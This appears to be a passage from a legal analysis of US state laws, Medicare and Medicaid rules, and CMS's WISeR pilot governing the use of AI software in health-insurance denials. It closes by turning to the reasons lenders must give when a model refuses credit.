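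Maryland also has a flat ban. The General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) provides that a software tool "may not deny, delay or modify health care services", and the enacted law kept the ban, according to Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics, a law firm's newsletter. The bill also requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used such a tool "in making the adverse decision". That report would serve little purpose if the ban already excluded software from every part of a denial, so the physician is probably allowed to use the agent's draft.

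### The Texas rule: "wholly or partly"

The Texas Legislature prohibited a utilization review agent, the company that performs the review, from using an automated decision system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". A physician who adopts the software's reasons has arguably let it make part of the determination. The act's definition of an automated decision system supports this reading because it covers systems that only "suggest, or recommend" a decision. If the legislature had meant to stop only software that denies care by itself, it would have had little reason to include systems that recommend decisions or to add the word "partly".

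The bill's history supports the opposite reading. *Bill Analysis* (Gee, 2025) explains that the bill originally banned using AI as the sole basis for a denial. In March 2025 a Senate committee replaced that ban with a much stricter one. That version of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025) would have barred using software "in any way to suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" an adverse determination. It would plainly have prohibited the agent's draft. Before passing the bill, legislators removed every verb in that list except "make" and deleted "support" from the definition. Courts often infer from such deletions that the legislature did not want the effect of the deleted words, although some judges give drafts little weight.

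Both readings are plausible, so a health plan that relies on denials drafted by an agent in Texas takes a real legal risk. It can reduce that risk by having the agent gather the records and extract the treatment dates without recommending an outcome. The physician would then decide and record her reasons, which the agent would turn into a letter. The act allows software for "administrative support", and typing up a decision that a physician has already made fits that exception well.

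Texas's ban on insurers' use of AI covers only adverse determinations, so insurers may still automate approvals. The Kansas researchers overstate the ban when they write that Texas insurers may use AI only for administrative support or fraud detection.

The table lists the 2025 and 2026 laws on these denials alongside California's act. Its fourth column gives the likely result when an agent drafts a denial and a physician signs it.

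| State and law | Rule on software | Who must decide | Agent drafts, physician signs | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | May not deny, delay or modify care | Licensed physician or competent professional | Lawful if she considers the case herself | January 2025 |
| Texas SB 815 | May not make an adverse determination "wholly or partly" | Other Texas provisions apply | Doubtful | September 2025, for plans issued or renewed from January 2026 |
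| Maryland HB 820 | May not deny, delay or modify care | Other Maryland provisions apply | Probably lawful | October 2025 |
| Nebraska LB 77 | AI may not be the sole basis | Physician, or clinical peer if the requester is not a physician | Lawful if she makes the decision | January 2026 |
| Washington SB 5395 | AI may not be the sole means | Licensed physician or health professional | Lawful if she considers the case herself | June 2026 |
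| Arizona HB 2175 | No sole reliance on any other source | Insurer's medical director | Lawful if she is the director and judges independently | July 2026 |
| Iowa HF 2635 | AI may not be the sole basis | Specialist in the same or a similar field, from January 2027 | Lawful if she qualifies and decides | July 2026 |
| Alabama SB 63 | Must use the patient's own clinical information | Physician or other competent professional | Lawful if she makes the decision | October 2026 |
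| Colorado HB 26-1139 | No denial solely on AI output without human approval | Competent regulated professional | Lawful | January 2027 |
| Georgia SB 444 | No adverse determination before human review | Clinical peer must take part | Lawful if she is a clinical peer | January 2027 |
| Utah SB 319 | No sole reliance on any other source | Reviewer who knows the condition or consults a specialist | Lawful if she judges independently | January 2027 |

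Connecticut and Illinois complete RISE's count of 13. RISE lists Illinois for a 2026 law on payment reductions, but an earlier Illinois law, in force since January 2025, reserves adverse determinations for licensed health professionals. As of July 2026, similar bills were pending in Pennsylvania and Oklahoma, and others had failed in New Hampshire and Louisiana, according to National Law Review.

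### Who counts as a qualified reviewer

California, Washington, Alabama and Colorado let health professionals other than physicians deny requests they are competent to judge. Under these laws, a physiotherapist could perhaps deny further physiotherapy, but would have trouble showing competence to deny a heart operation. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) also requires, unusually, that the reviewer be competent to evaluate "any recommendation or conclusion of artificial intelligence" in light of the patient's clinical issues. It gives no test for that competence, but a plan would struggle to defend a reviewer who had never learned what the software considers or where it tends to go wrong.

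Nebraska normally requires a physician to make the denial. If the person who requested the care is not a physician, the decision may instead come from a clinical peer, meaning a provider in a specialty that typically manages the condition. Either may hold a licence from any US jurisdiction, whereas Arkansas requires an Arkansas licence. On appeal, the reviewer must be a physician who took no part in the first decision, has no financial interest in the outcome, and either shares the ordering doctor's specialty or has experience treating the condition.

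From January 2027, even an initial denial of a physician's request in Iowa must come from a physician in the same or a similar specialty who has the training to treat the condition. If an orthopaedic surgeon orders a knee MRI, a family doctor at the plan will not be able to refuse it. Requests from other providers go to a "clinical peer", who in Iowa must share the requester's specialty and have experience of the condition or treatment. New York's older statute also uses a peer standard and, according to Holland & Knight, requires the reviewer to have the same profession and specialty as the treating provider. Because the states define the standard differently, a reviewer who qualifies in one may not qualify in another.

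The Texas committee bill would have required a Texas-licensed physician in the same or a similar specialty, but the enacted law dropped the requirement. Utah's *S.B. 274* falls between these two versions by requiring the person who denies a request to know the patient's condition or consult a specialist who does.

States also differ in what plans must tell the doctor about the reviewer. Iowa's plans must attest to the reviewer's board certifications, specialty and education, and the reviewer must sign the statement of reasons. Washington requires plans to give both the doctor and the patient the credentials and specialty of the person who had "clinical oversight" of the determination. These disclosures make it easier to catch a mismatch, such as a dermatologist denying knee surgery, but they reveal little about how closely anyone read the file.

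### Delays and partial approvals

California's ban covers delaying or reducing a request, as well as refusing it, when the ground is medical necessity. If an agent returns an MRI request because a form lacks a signature, it has probably not broken the rule. If it asks for another month of physiotherapy records because the scan may be unnecessary, the patient could argue that software has delayed care on medical grounds. A cautious plan would have a clinician approve that kind of records request before the agent sends it.

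Iowa bars AI from being the sole basis for a decision to "deny, delay, or downgrade" a request. Downgrading includes moving an urgent request into the standard queue as well as substituting a lower level of care. An agent that sorts incoming requests can therefore make a restricted decision through a routing step that looks clerical. From 2027, an Iowa specialist must make denials and downgrades, but that rule does not mention delays.

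Nebraska also limits delay by setting deadlines. A plan currently has 72 hours to decide an urgent request and seven days for others once it has the necessary information. If the plan misses the deadline, the law treats the care as authorized, regardless of whether a person or a program caused the delay.

Partial approvals raise a similar problem. When a plan approves six therapy sessions out of twelve, it has modified the request, so statutes that cover modifications clearly apply. Colorado's clause covers only a "denial of coverage", so a plan there might argue that it approved the request in part, although the natural reply is that it denied the other six sessions. In Washington, when a carrier approves a less intensive service than the doctor requested, its electronic system must mark this as an adverse decision, which the patient can then appeal.

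### Refusals that fall outside these laws

Most of these laws apply only to medical-necessity denials, so plans generally don't need a clinician to deny a request for administrative reasons or because of a contract exclusion. In Nebraska, a doctor whose request is denied on medical grounds may discuss it with the plan's reviewer, but the law neither requires nor allows that discussion when the denial is based on a contract exclusion.

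A health plan chooses which reason to give for a denial, so it can influence which law applies. Calling a new type of scan "experimental" instead of unnecessary still requires a medical judgement about the evidence for it. Texas's definition of adverse determination includes experimental and investigational care, so its ban on automated denials applies. Arizona's bill originally covered experimental status too, but an amendment recorded by the Arizona State Senate (2025) narrowed the review to medical necessity. California's phrase "in whole or in part" offers some protection against relabelling because the rule applies even when medical necessity is only one of the reasons.

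Maryland prohibits software from denying care during utilization review, and the wording does not limit the ban to medical-necessity denials. Read literally, it could also stop a program from rejecting a request on administrative grounds, although the surrounding provisions mostly concern clinical decisions.

Alabama, Iowa, Utah and Washington wrote their AI rules for prior authorization, so those rules offer little help when a plan refuses to pay for care that the patient has already received without advance approval. California and Arizona cover refusals both before and after care.

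These laws may also leave out Medicaid patients. California applies its software provisions to Medicaid managed care only to the extent that the state obtains any necessary federal approval. Washington's legislature did not include Medicaid managed care plans but said it intended to add them "as soon as feasible".

A plan can accept that care was necessary and still reduce what it pays by downcoding, which means paying a claim as if the provider had performed a cheaper service than the one billed. For example, a hospital might bill for a complex emergency visit and receive the rate for a simple one. Because the patient has already had the treatment, a rule about denying care may not apply.

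Indiana's HB 1271 has been in force since July 2026. According to Holland & Knight, it bars insurers from using an automated tool as the sole basis for downcoding a claim on medical-necessity grounds unless an employee or contractor reviews the patient's medical record. RISE describes the reviewer as a health care professional, which would be a stricter requirement. The law also bars providers from using an automated tool to submit a claim unless a person involved in preparing the claim reviews it first.

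A broader Illinois rule takes effect in January 2028. *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026) reports that automated tools may flag claims, but a person must make or review every downcoding decision under the medical profession's current coding guidelines. This requirement applies whether or not the decision concerns medical necessity, so insurers cannot avoid it by treating a reduction as a billing correction. The act expressly excludes self-insured ERISA plans.

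### How states enforce the rules

California has some of the heaviest sanctions. Its managed-care regulator can impose a penalty for each failure to meet the section's requirements, and a wilful violation by a health care service plan is a crime. The regulator must also examine compliance during its periodic on-site survey of each plan, whether or not a patient has noticed a problem, and discuss the findings in its report.

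Texas and Nebraska let their insurance regulators audit a plan's automated systems at any time. Nebraska's regulator may hire an outside firm to do so, which could help a small department examine complex software. Nebraska also bans paying review companies, or rewarding or penalizing individual reviewers, based on how many denials they issue. This ban protects the human decision in a way that inspecting the software cannot, because a physician with a denial target has a reason to accept an AI agent's draft denial.

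Iowa's insurance commissioner can use the state's existing trade-practice remedies and can suspend a company's authority to conduct utilization review after finding a pattern of violations. A suspension would cost a large insurer far more than most fines.

Alabama's law is much weaker. A plan can satisfy the act's requirements through an "attestation" by a representative who reasonably relies on internal policies and outside vendors. As the statute is worded, this includes the requirement that a clinician make every denial. If the regulator suspects a violation, it may ask the plan for an explanation and then hold a hearing. A first finding of a violation leads to a corrective plan. Repeated violations that amount to a general business practice can bring a fine of up to $5,000, which is less than many hospital stays cost. The regulator can also suspend or revoke the plan's licence, a serious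 penalty that it may hesitate to impose on an insurer with many members.

Several states rely mainly on reporting. Washington carriers must tell the insurance commissioner what percentage of their prior-authorization denials were made with the help of AI. Colorado carriers must disclose where in the process they use AI and who reviews its output, and their systems must keep audit logs. Maryland's HB 1563, in force since June 2026, strengthened the state's quarterly reporting requirements. According to Holland & Knight, insurers there must explain any rise in denials for a type of service of 10% or more in a year, or 25% or more over three years. Such a rise gives the commissioner a reason to examine that service first, though it does not prove that software is at fault.

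ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* describes a 2025 bulletin from the state's insurance department. After a change in the law, medical directors no longer have to physically sign written denials, but insurers must keep internal records that identify the director responsible. A signature was never strong evidence of independent judgement, but without one, an insurer needs some other record that the director reviewed the individual case, such as a note of the facts behind the decision.

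### Objections from insurers and physicians

The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) reports that insurance industry representatives urged the National Council of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers, not to draft a model law on insurers' AI because it would be "premature". The insurance regulators' survey gives this view some support, since few insurers reported using AI for denials. Far more were using or exploring it to approve prior-authorization requests, including 68% of companies selling individual major medical policies, according to the Kansas researchers.

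The same figures suggest that the laws place little burden on insurers, since they can still legally automate approvals. The survey also leaves out much of what worries physicians. A company that uses AI to score requests or draft reasons, and then has a clinician issue the denial, could truthfully answer that it does not use AI to deny requests.

A stronger objection is that clinician review raises costs. The Kansas researchers cite MACPAC's finding that, in some studies, prior authorization reduced spending without harming the quality of care. If each denial needs a scarce specialist, as Iowa will require, plans may stop challenging some wasteful treatment and pass the expense on in premiums. The objection is weaker against a rule that requires only a clinician, because many states had such rules long before AI became an issue. In those states, a new clause on software adds paperwork and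 audits but few reviewers.

Some insurers have accepted the rules. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska worked with the state's hospital and medical associations on LB 77 and praised the result. Besides limiting denials, the act gave insurers a standard request form and allowed for digital tools, so the company's support does not show that it would have welcomed the AI clause alone.

Physicians' organizations supported many of these bills. The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Warn of AI-driven Medical Claim Denials, Urge Legislators to Act* (2025) argued that reviewing claims should be left to physicians, who can make nuanced judgements about each patient. MedChi's *House Bill 820* (2025) supported Maryland's bill on behalf of the state's physicians. In an American Medical Association survey, 61% of physicians were concerned that health plans' use of AI was increasing denials,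 though the survey does not establish that it was.

Accountability is a stronger reason for requiring a clinician than knowledge of the patient. A licensed physician can explain a refusal to the treating doctor and can be disciplined by a medical board. Colorado's declaration includes this reason in its call for clinicians "who are accountable for these decisions". The office of Senator Josh Becker, who sponsored California's act, argues that an algorithm "does not fully know and understand a patient's medical history and needs". This is true, but the plan's physician has usually never met the patient either and works from the same file.

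Some supporters also doubt that a human decision-maker is enough. Sheyner, a journalist who covered California's bill, quotes a report's warning that reviewers "may face pressure to rubber-stamp the recommendations of algorithms", even where software only approves requests. Arizona and Utah address this by requiring independent judgement, and California by listing what the clinician must consider. But California, Colorado and Texas set no minimum time for reading a file and no limit on how many denials one clinician may issue in a day. The Texas committee bill would have addressed the pressure directly by hiding the software's recommendation from the physician, much as Mello and colleagues propose for complex requests.

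## Medicare and Medicaid rules on who may deny coverage

In Medicare Advantage, federal regulations replace state laws on clinician review. A plan must have a clinician review a medical-necessity denial before sending it. Medicaid managed care plans must have "an individual" with suitable expertise make such decisions. The question of who may deny coverage seldom arose in traditional Medicare until CMS began its WISeR pilot in January 2026.

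### Two duties on Medicare Advantage plans

A Medicare Advantage denial must satisfy two sections of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 422.101 limits the grounds for denial, and section 422.566 specifies who must review the decision before the plan issues it.

Section 422.101(b) requires a Medicare Advantage plan to follow Medicare's own coverage criteria, including national coverage determinations written by CMS and local ones written by Medicare's regional contractors. A plan may add its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and it must publish them with the supporting evidence. Under 422.101(c), the plan must also consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. The current requirements come from an April 2023 rule that took effect in January 2024, according to DLA Piper's *CMS issues FAQ to Medicare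 Advantage organizations* (2024).

If a plan expects to refuse all or part of a request as medically unnecessary, section 422.566(d) requires a physician or other appropriate health care professional to review the decision before the plan issues it (FindLaw text as of January 2025). The reviewer must have "sufficient medical and other expertise, including knowledge of Medicare coverage criteria", and a current, unrestricted licence from any US state or territory.

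Each duty prohibits some denials that the other would allow. Suppose software compares a request for a knee MRI with Medicare's criteria and the patient's full record, correctly finds that she does not qualify, and sends the denial itself. The plan has broken 422.566(d) because no clinician reviewed the decision. Now suppose a qualified physician reviews and signs a denial based only on a model's finding that similar patients rarely benefited from the scan. The plan has broken 422.101(c) because nobody considered this patient's circumstances.

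The regulation requires a clinician to review the denial but does not require the clinician to make it. An AI agent may therefore assemble the file, recommend a denial and draft the letter, much as it may under Colorado's new statute. The plan must also employ a physician as medical director. According to *Code of Federal Regulations (alpha)*, an unofficial online copy, the director is responsible for the clinical accuracy of all the plan's medical-necessity decisions. These include approvals, which software may issue without a clinician's review.

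The regulation gives less protection to a patient whose request is delayed rather than denied. It treats a failure to approve care in time as a decision she can challenge if the delay would harm her health. But the plan must have a clinician review the request only when it expects to issue a denial, so software that stalls a request never triggers that duty.

KFF notes that many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials made on clinical grounds. In Medicare Advantage, the pledge adds little to what the regulation already requires. It could matter more for self-funded employer plans, which have no such rule, but the pledge is voluntary.

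### CMS's guidance on algorithms

Neither regulation mentions AI. On 6 February 2024, CMS sent plans a memo of frequently asked questions that applied both regulations to algorithms, apparently in response to lawsuits against Medicare Advantage plans, according to Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*. National Law Review's *CMS Issues Guidance on Usage of AI in Making Coverage Determinations* (2024) explains that plans may use software to assist with coverage decisions but remain responsible for making sure that it follows the rules. A plan is responsible for an unlawful denial even if it bought the software from a vendor.

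AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans* quotes the central passage of CMS's guidance, under which an algorithm breaks the rules if it bases its decision on "a larger data set instead of the individual patient's medical history", the patient's doctor's advice and the notes on the patient's care. Because of the word "instead", a plan may use a predictive model as long as the plan also bases its decision on the patient's own record, whereas Alabama's law, read literally, would ban every predictive model.

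Under the memo, a plan also may not let a model change Medicare's coverage criteria as it learns, because those criteria are public and fixed until formally revised. The model also may not apply criteria that the plan has not published. The plan therefore has a legal problem if its vendor treats the scoring method as a trade secret and the score works as a hidden test for coverage.

### When software predicts the length of a stay

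CMS gives the example of post-acute care, the nursing or rehabilitation a patient receives after leaving the hospital. A plan may use software to help predict how long a patient will need this care, but it may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer meets Medicare's requirements for that level of care.

Suppose an 82-year-old woman enters a skilled nursing facility after breaking her hip, and her plan's software predicts a 17-day stay by comparing her with earlier patients. The plan can use that prediction to schedule a review for day 14 or to arrange equipment at her home. On day 16, her therapist's notes show that an infection interrupted her exercises and that she still can't get out of bed safely. Medicare covers a stay like hers for up to 100 days in a benefit period, as long as she needs daily skilled nursing or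 therapy that she can practically get only in such a facility. She still needs that care, so coverage must continue after day 17.

The rule can also work against her. If she had recovered by day 12, the plan could have ended coverage then, five days earlier than the software predicted. The prediction is only an estimate of when she will stop meeting Medicare's criteria, which neither limit coverage to 17 days nor guarantee it for that long.

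An AI agent could do much of the work involved in ending coverage of a nursing stay. It could collect the therapy notes each morning, compare them with the level-of-care requirements and draft a termination notice when the patient seems well enough. The plan would still need a current assessment of the patient's condition, and it would be safer to have a clinician check the draft against that assessment. Section 422.566(d) does not clearly cover this step, because it refers to "the initial review of the request" and nobody files a request to end care. But the same regulation counts the premature discontinuation of authorized treatment as a coverage decision, and a plan would struggle to justify requiring a clinician to review the refusal of a scan but not the end of a nursing stay.

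The guidance is less clear about predictions that influence coverage decisions without formally making them. A plan could reassess every patient and still judge its staff by how closely actual stays match the predicted ones. Patients allege something close to this in the litigation over a tool called nH Predict. Each termination would rest on a clinical assessment on paper, so a regulator would have to look at the staff's targets as well as the individual files to find out whether the prediction was the real reason coverage ended.

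### The proposal on AI and equity

CMS went further in a rule it proposed in late 2024. The rule would have required Medicare Advantage plans to provide services equitably, whether a human or an automated system was involved, and stated that existing bans on discrimination apply when a plan uses AI. Its definition of an automated system covered software that makes or aids decisions and excluded only passive computing infrastructure, such as networks and storage.

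A separate part of the same proposal would have prohibited a plan from using its own coverage criteria to deny basic benefits automatically, without an individual decision on medical necessity. Section 422.101(c) arguably forbids this already, but an explicit ban would have been easier to enforce.

KFF reports that the Trump administration did not finalize the AI provisions. The April 2025 final rule also left out the ban on automatic denials. Plans must still comply with prohibitions on discrimination, including Medicare's ban on discriminating by health status. The AI provisions would have stated clearly how those prohibitions apply to software, which would have given plans a reason to test for bias before a patient complains.

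The April 2025 rule did change some procedures that affect automated review. It confirmed that patients can appeal decisions a plan makes while they are receiving care, such as reclassifying a hospital admission as an outpatient stay. A plan also now needs evidence of fraud or an obvious error to reopen an inpatient admission it has already approved, so it can't use software to reverse old approvals that look unnecessary in hindsight. In May 2026, KFF still cited the 2023 regulation and the 2024 memo as the federal limits on AI in these plans' medical-necessity decisions.

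### WISeR brings AI review to traditional Medicare

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model began on 1 January 2026 and is scheduled to run until the end of 2031. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) points out that CMS announced the model in June 2025, within days of celebrating the insurers' pledge to cut back on prior authorization. The model and the pledge are more compatible than they appear, since CMS says it aims to remove excessive reviews and add reviews where it suspects waste.

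The pilot operates in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that it covers 13 services. These include steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that the agency chose services that have published coverage criteria and a history of fraud, waste or inappropriate use. The agency excluded emergency care and services whose delay would put patients at substantial risk.

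Ensemble's *The WISeR Model* names the six contractors as Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter. Each handles one state. They apply Medicare's existing criteria and do not set coverage policy.

A doctor who plans a spinal injection can ask the contractor for approval first. The contractor should normally answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. An approval is valid for 120 days. If the doctor gives the injection without asking, Medicare holds the claim while the contractor requests and reviews the records. Prior authorization is therefore formally optional, but a clinic that skips it risks not being paid for the injection.

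CMS wants software to approve requests automatically "wherever possible". Refusals, which it calls non-affirmations, need a person, but its documents describe that person's role differently. One FAQ answer states that a clinician with relevant expertise "must review every non-affirmation", while another states that an appropriately licensed clinician, "not a machine", will make any recommendation to refuse. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) tells the contractor to have its clinicians conduct a medical review and "confirm" that the request does not meet requirements. The word "confirm" suggests that software may reach that conclusion first. An agent's draft denial would probably be acceptable if a clinician then examined the request herself.

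Some unfavourable outcomes need no medical review. A contractor can dismiss a prior authorization request because the patient's Medicare number is missing or the doctor sent it to the wrong state's contractor. If a clinic skips prior authorization and then doesn't send the records within 45 days, Medicare denies the claim. If the clinic does send them, the guide tells contractors to use technology and clinicians "as applicable", which is looser than its instruction for prior authorization requests.

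After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician with expertise in the condition. Contractors must exempt doctors from the process if they submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have 90% of them approved. The first exemptions were due in July 2026.

### How CMS pays the contractors

A WISeR contractor earns nothing for an approval. For each refusal that stands, CMS starts with what Medicare typically spends on the service in that area. It subtracts a discount for the share of claims that Medicare was already denying as unnecessary in 2025, multiplies the rest by 25%, and adjusts the result for quality:

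payment = typical spending × (1 − earlier denial rate) × 25% × quality multiplier

If a procedure typically costs Medicare $1,000 and the state's previous denial rate for it was 10%, the contractor can earn 25% of $900, or $225, for a refusal. The quality multiplier is 100% for a good score, 95% for a middling one and 90% for the worst, so a contractor with the worst score would still receive $202.50.

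CMS argues in the FAQ that the design discourages wrongful refusals. The contractor pays for processing every resubmission and receives at most one payment per patient. It loses that payment if it approves a resubmission within 120 days or if the patient or doctor later wins an appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a contractor that is often wrong.

Most of these safeguards depend on the doctor or patient contesting a refusal. If the doctor gives up after the first refusal, the contractor keeps its $225, even if the refusal was wrong. Resubmitting takes clinic staff time, and appealing is harder still. DLA Piper (2026) explains that nobody can appeal a refusal until the doctor has provided the service and submitted a claim. Before providing the service, the doctor must warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not cover it. A patient refused an implanted nerve stimulator would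 therefore have to undergo surgery and risk being billed for it to find out whether the refusal was right. Few patients are likely to do so, which leaves audits to catch most of the errors.

DLA Piper compares WISeR to earlier Medicare audits by contractors working for contingency fees, whose denials led to a large backlog of appeals. Nebraska's LB 77 bans paying review companies according to how many denials they issue, which is roughly how CMS pays WISeR contractors. A clinician at one of these contractors may have no personal target, but her employer's revenue depends on the requests she refuses.

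There is a reasonable argument for paying contractors this way. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so clinics earn more by doing more, and some bill for expensive procedures that don't help the patient. A contractor with a flat fee would have little reason to look hard for waste. CMS could have kept the incentive to find waste and weakened the bias towards refusal by paying for accurate approvals as well as accurate denials, or by letting a poor quality score reduce the fee by much more than a tenth.

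### Delays and errors in the first year

The early problems were mostly failures to answer on time. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors between January and March. The letters became public in October 2026 through a records lawsuit. On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Three weeks later, it wrote to Zyter in Arizona after learning that the company had sent no decision letters. Innovaccer missed the 5 January opening date for its Ohio doctors' portal and then an extended deadline in February, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

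The letter to Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, addresses the quality of the decisions more directly. CMS wrote that some decision letters were blank or unfinished, and that the company's pattern of denials made the agency question whether Virtix was following the programme's guidance. A blank letter defeats much of the purpose of clinician review, because the treating doctor can't tell what the clinician found missing or what to send next.

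Genzeon took full responsibility for its backlog and told CMS it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical faults and a compressed launch schedule, and said its clinical reviews were unaffected. The software failures CMS documented in these cases were in portals and letters. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* likewise attributes some delays to Ohio's portal and to billing mismatches in Arizona, not to the AI.

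Hospitals in Washington state reported long waits well into spring. Responses to the University of Washington's medical system took 15 to 20 days on average in April, and almost 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal injections, according to the *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office. Hanson cites a state hospital association survey of 16 hospitals that month, which found that procedures hospitals used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. Cantwell is a Democrat and the hospitals lose revenue when Medicare refuses a procedure, so neither is neutral, but their account of slow responses matches what CMS was telling the contractors.

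Tahir describes one affected patient, Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had for years driven two and a half hours each quarter for a spinal injection. In February, he arrived to learn that he needed approval, and he had to make the trip again about a month later. His clinic then wanted a third visit to record how he felt, and he didn't go. Cases like his are never recorded as denials, though the patient may go without the care.

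The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital-rights group that sued for the records, draws a harsher conclusion. Writing for EFF, Cohen (2026) says in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that roughly 1,000 pages of records show widespread delays and denials, "operational chaos" and reports of patient harm. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, reports an 83-day wait and says the lawsuit revealed 5,944 denials. Judging whether reviewers were too strict would also require the total number of requests and some check on which denials were wrong. Hanson cautions that the letters from CMS do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

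CMS has defended the results as temporary. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS Innovation Center, said he expected WISeR's approval rates to differ at first from those in Medicare Advantage, PYMNTS reports. By this account, approvals should become more common as doctors learn what to document. The explanation is plausible, but it implies that some early refusals resulted from missing paperwork rather than unnecessary treatment.

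### What happened to the number of procedures

The best evidence on the pilot's effect is an October 2026 *JAMA* study by Neprash and Barnett, which Levin-Scherz (2026) summarizes in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. Neprash and Barnett used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the first half of the year. Spinal steroid injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere. The other targeted services fell by 22% in the pilot states and by 4% elsewhere. Relative to other states, they estimated declines of about 15% for the injections and about 20% for the other services.

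Use of the services that CMS had planned to include, but never did, showed no significant change, and this comparison makes it hard to attribute the drop to something else happening in those states. However, the records were not limited to Medicare patients, so the figures do not measure the effect on the people the pilot covers.

The effect faded between the first quarter and the second. Clinics may have learned how to get requests approved, or early backlogs may have delayed procedures that patients had later. The study could not determine whether the forgone procedures would have been wasteful. It also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of prior authorization itself, since doctors might well order fewer injections if nurses reviewed the same forms.

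### WISeR in Congress

Hanson reports that in May 2026, GAO concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. GAO also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress before the pilot took effect. CMS's position is that the companies merely check requests against existing policy. The two descriptions are in tension but can both be true, because the companies doing the checking now decide whether a patient's notes satisfy a criterion.

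In a party-line vote on 16 July, Senate Republicans blocked an attempt to repeal the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Hanson gives the count as 46 to 50. Some Republicans also oppose the pilot. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead left the pilot running.

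That law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. As of early December, the pilot continues, and CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services in later years. The Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act, introduced in December 2025, would stop the Innovation Center from testing any prior authorization in traditional Medicare, with or without AI, according to DLA Piper.

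### Medicaid's "individual" rule

Under 42 CFR 438.210(b)(3), a state's contract with a Medicaid managed care plan must require that any decision to deny a request, or to approve less than the doctor asked for, be made by "an individual" with appropriate expertise in the patient's medical, behavioural health or long-term care needs. KFF notes that the regulation does not explicitly address AI.

The wording probably still excludes software. The Supreme Court held in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) that "individual" ordinarily means a natural person, and a federal appeals court relied on that meaning in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) in deciding that an AI system could not be an inventor under patent law. Neither case concerned Medicaid, but a plan that let an AI agent issue denials would have to explain why "individual" means something different in the Medicaid rule.

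The Medicaid provision is stricter than the Medicare Advantage rule in that the individual must make the decision, not just review it. A plan whose staff approve the agent's denials in batches would find it harder to show compliance. The provision is looser about qualifications, requiring expertise but not a licence, so a state that wants a physician to decide must say so in its own law or in the contract. It also does not require the individual to disregard a software recommendation or to read a set amount of the file.

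The rule covers only managed care plans, so it does not apply when a state agency runs Medicaid and decides requests itself. Medicaid's other regulations do not directly address automation in prior authorization. CMS's 2024 memo does not apply to these state decisions either, because CMS addressed it to Medicare Advantage and Medicare-Medicaid plans. Whiteford, Taylor & Preston's *New CMS Guidance on Use of Algorithms and AI in Prior Authorizations* concludes that further limits in Medicaid would depend on the state agencies taking a position.

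MACPAC had issued draft recommendations on automation in Medicaid prior authorization by May 2026, according to KFF. The commission can only advise, so any new duty would have to come from Congress, CMS or the states. MACPAC found that states have little visibility into plans' software, and a state that doesn't know where a plan uses software can't easily check that an individual made each denial, as the existing rule requires. The state could use its contract to require the plan to disclose its tools, identify who decided each refused request and record what that person saw.

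## Explaining a credit refusal made by a model

Federal credit law lets software refuse a loan without human review, provided the lender can give the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B and the CFPB's official commentary on it set out how the lender must give those reasons. Much of their wording assumes the lender uses a scorecard, which assigns points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up, and it fits newer models less well.

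### Which decisions need reasons

Refusing a loan is the clearest case of adverse action, but the term also covers some decisions about existing accounts. Under the CFPB's definitions, a lender takes adverse action when it denies a request for a higher credit limit. It also takes adverse action when it closes an account or worsens its terms, unless it does the same to substantially all accounts of that class. If an AI agent monitors card accounts and lowers limits one customer at a time, nearly every cut would therefore require a notice. Declining a single purchase usually doesn't count as adverse action, for instance when the card has expired or the spending pattern suggests fraud.

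Refusing credit on the terms a customer requests is also adverse action, unless she accepts a counteroffer. For example, a bank takes adverse action if it turns down a car loan because the customer wants seven years to repay and it offers only five.

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days to give notice after it receives a completed application, refuses an incomplete one, or makes an unfavorable change to an existing account. If the file held enough data for a decision, the lender must give the real reasons for a refusal, even one made by software, and may not write "incomplete application".

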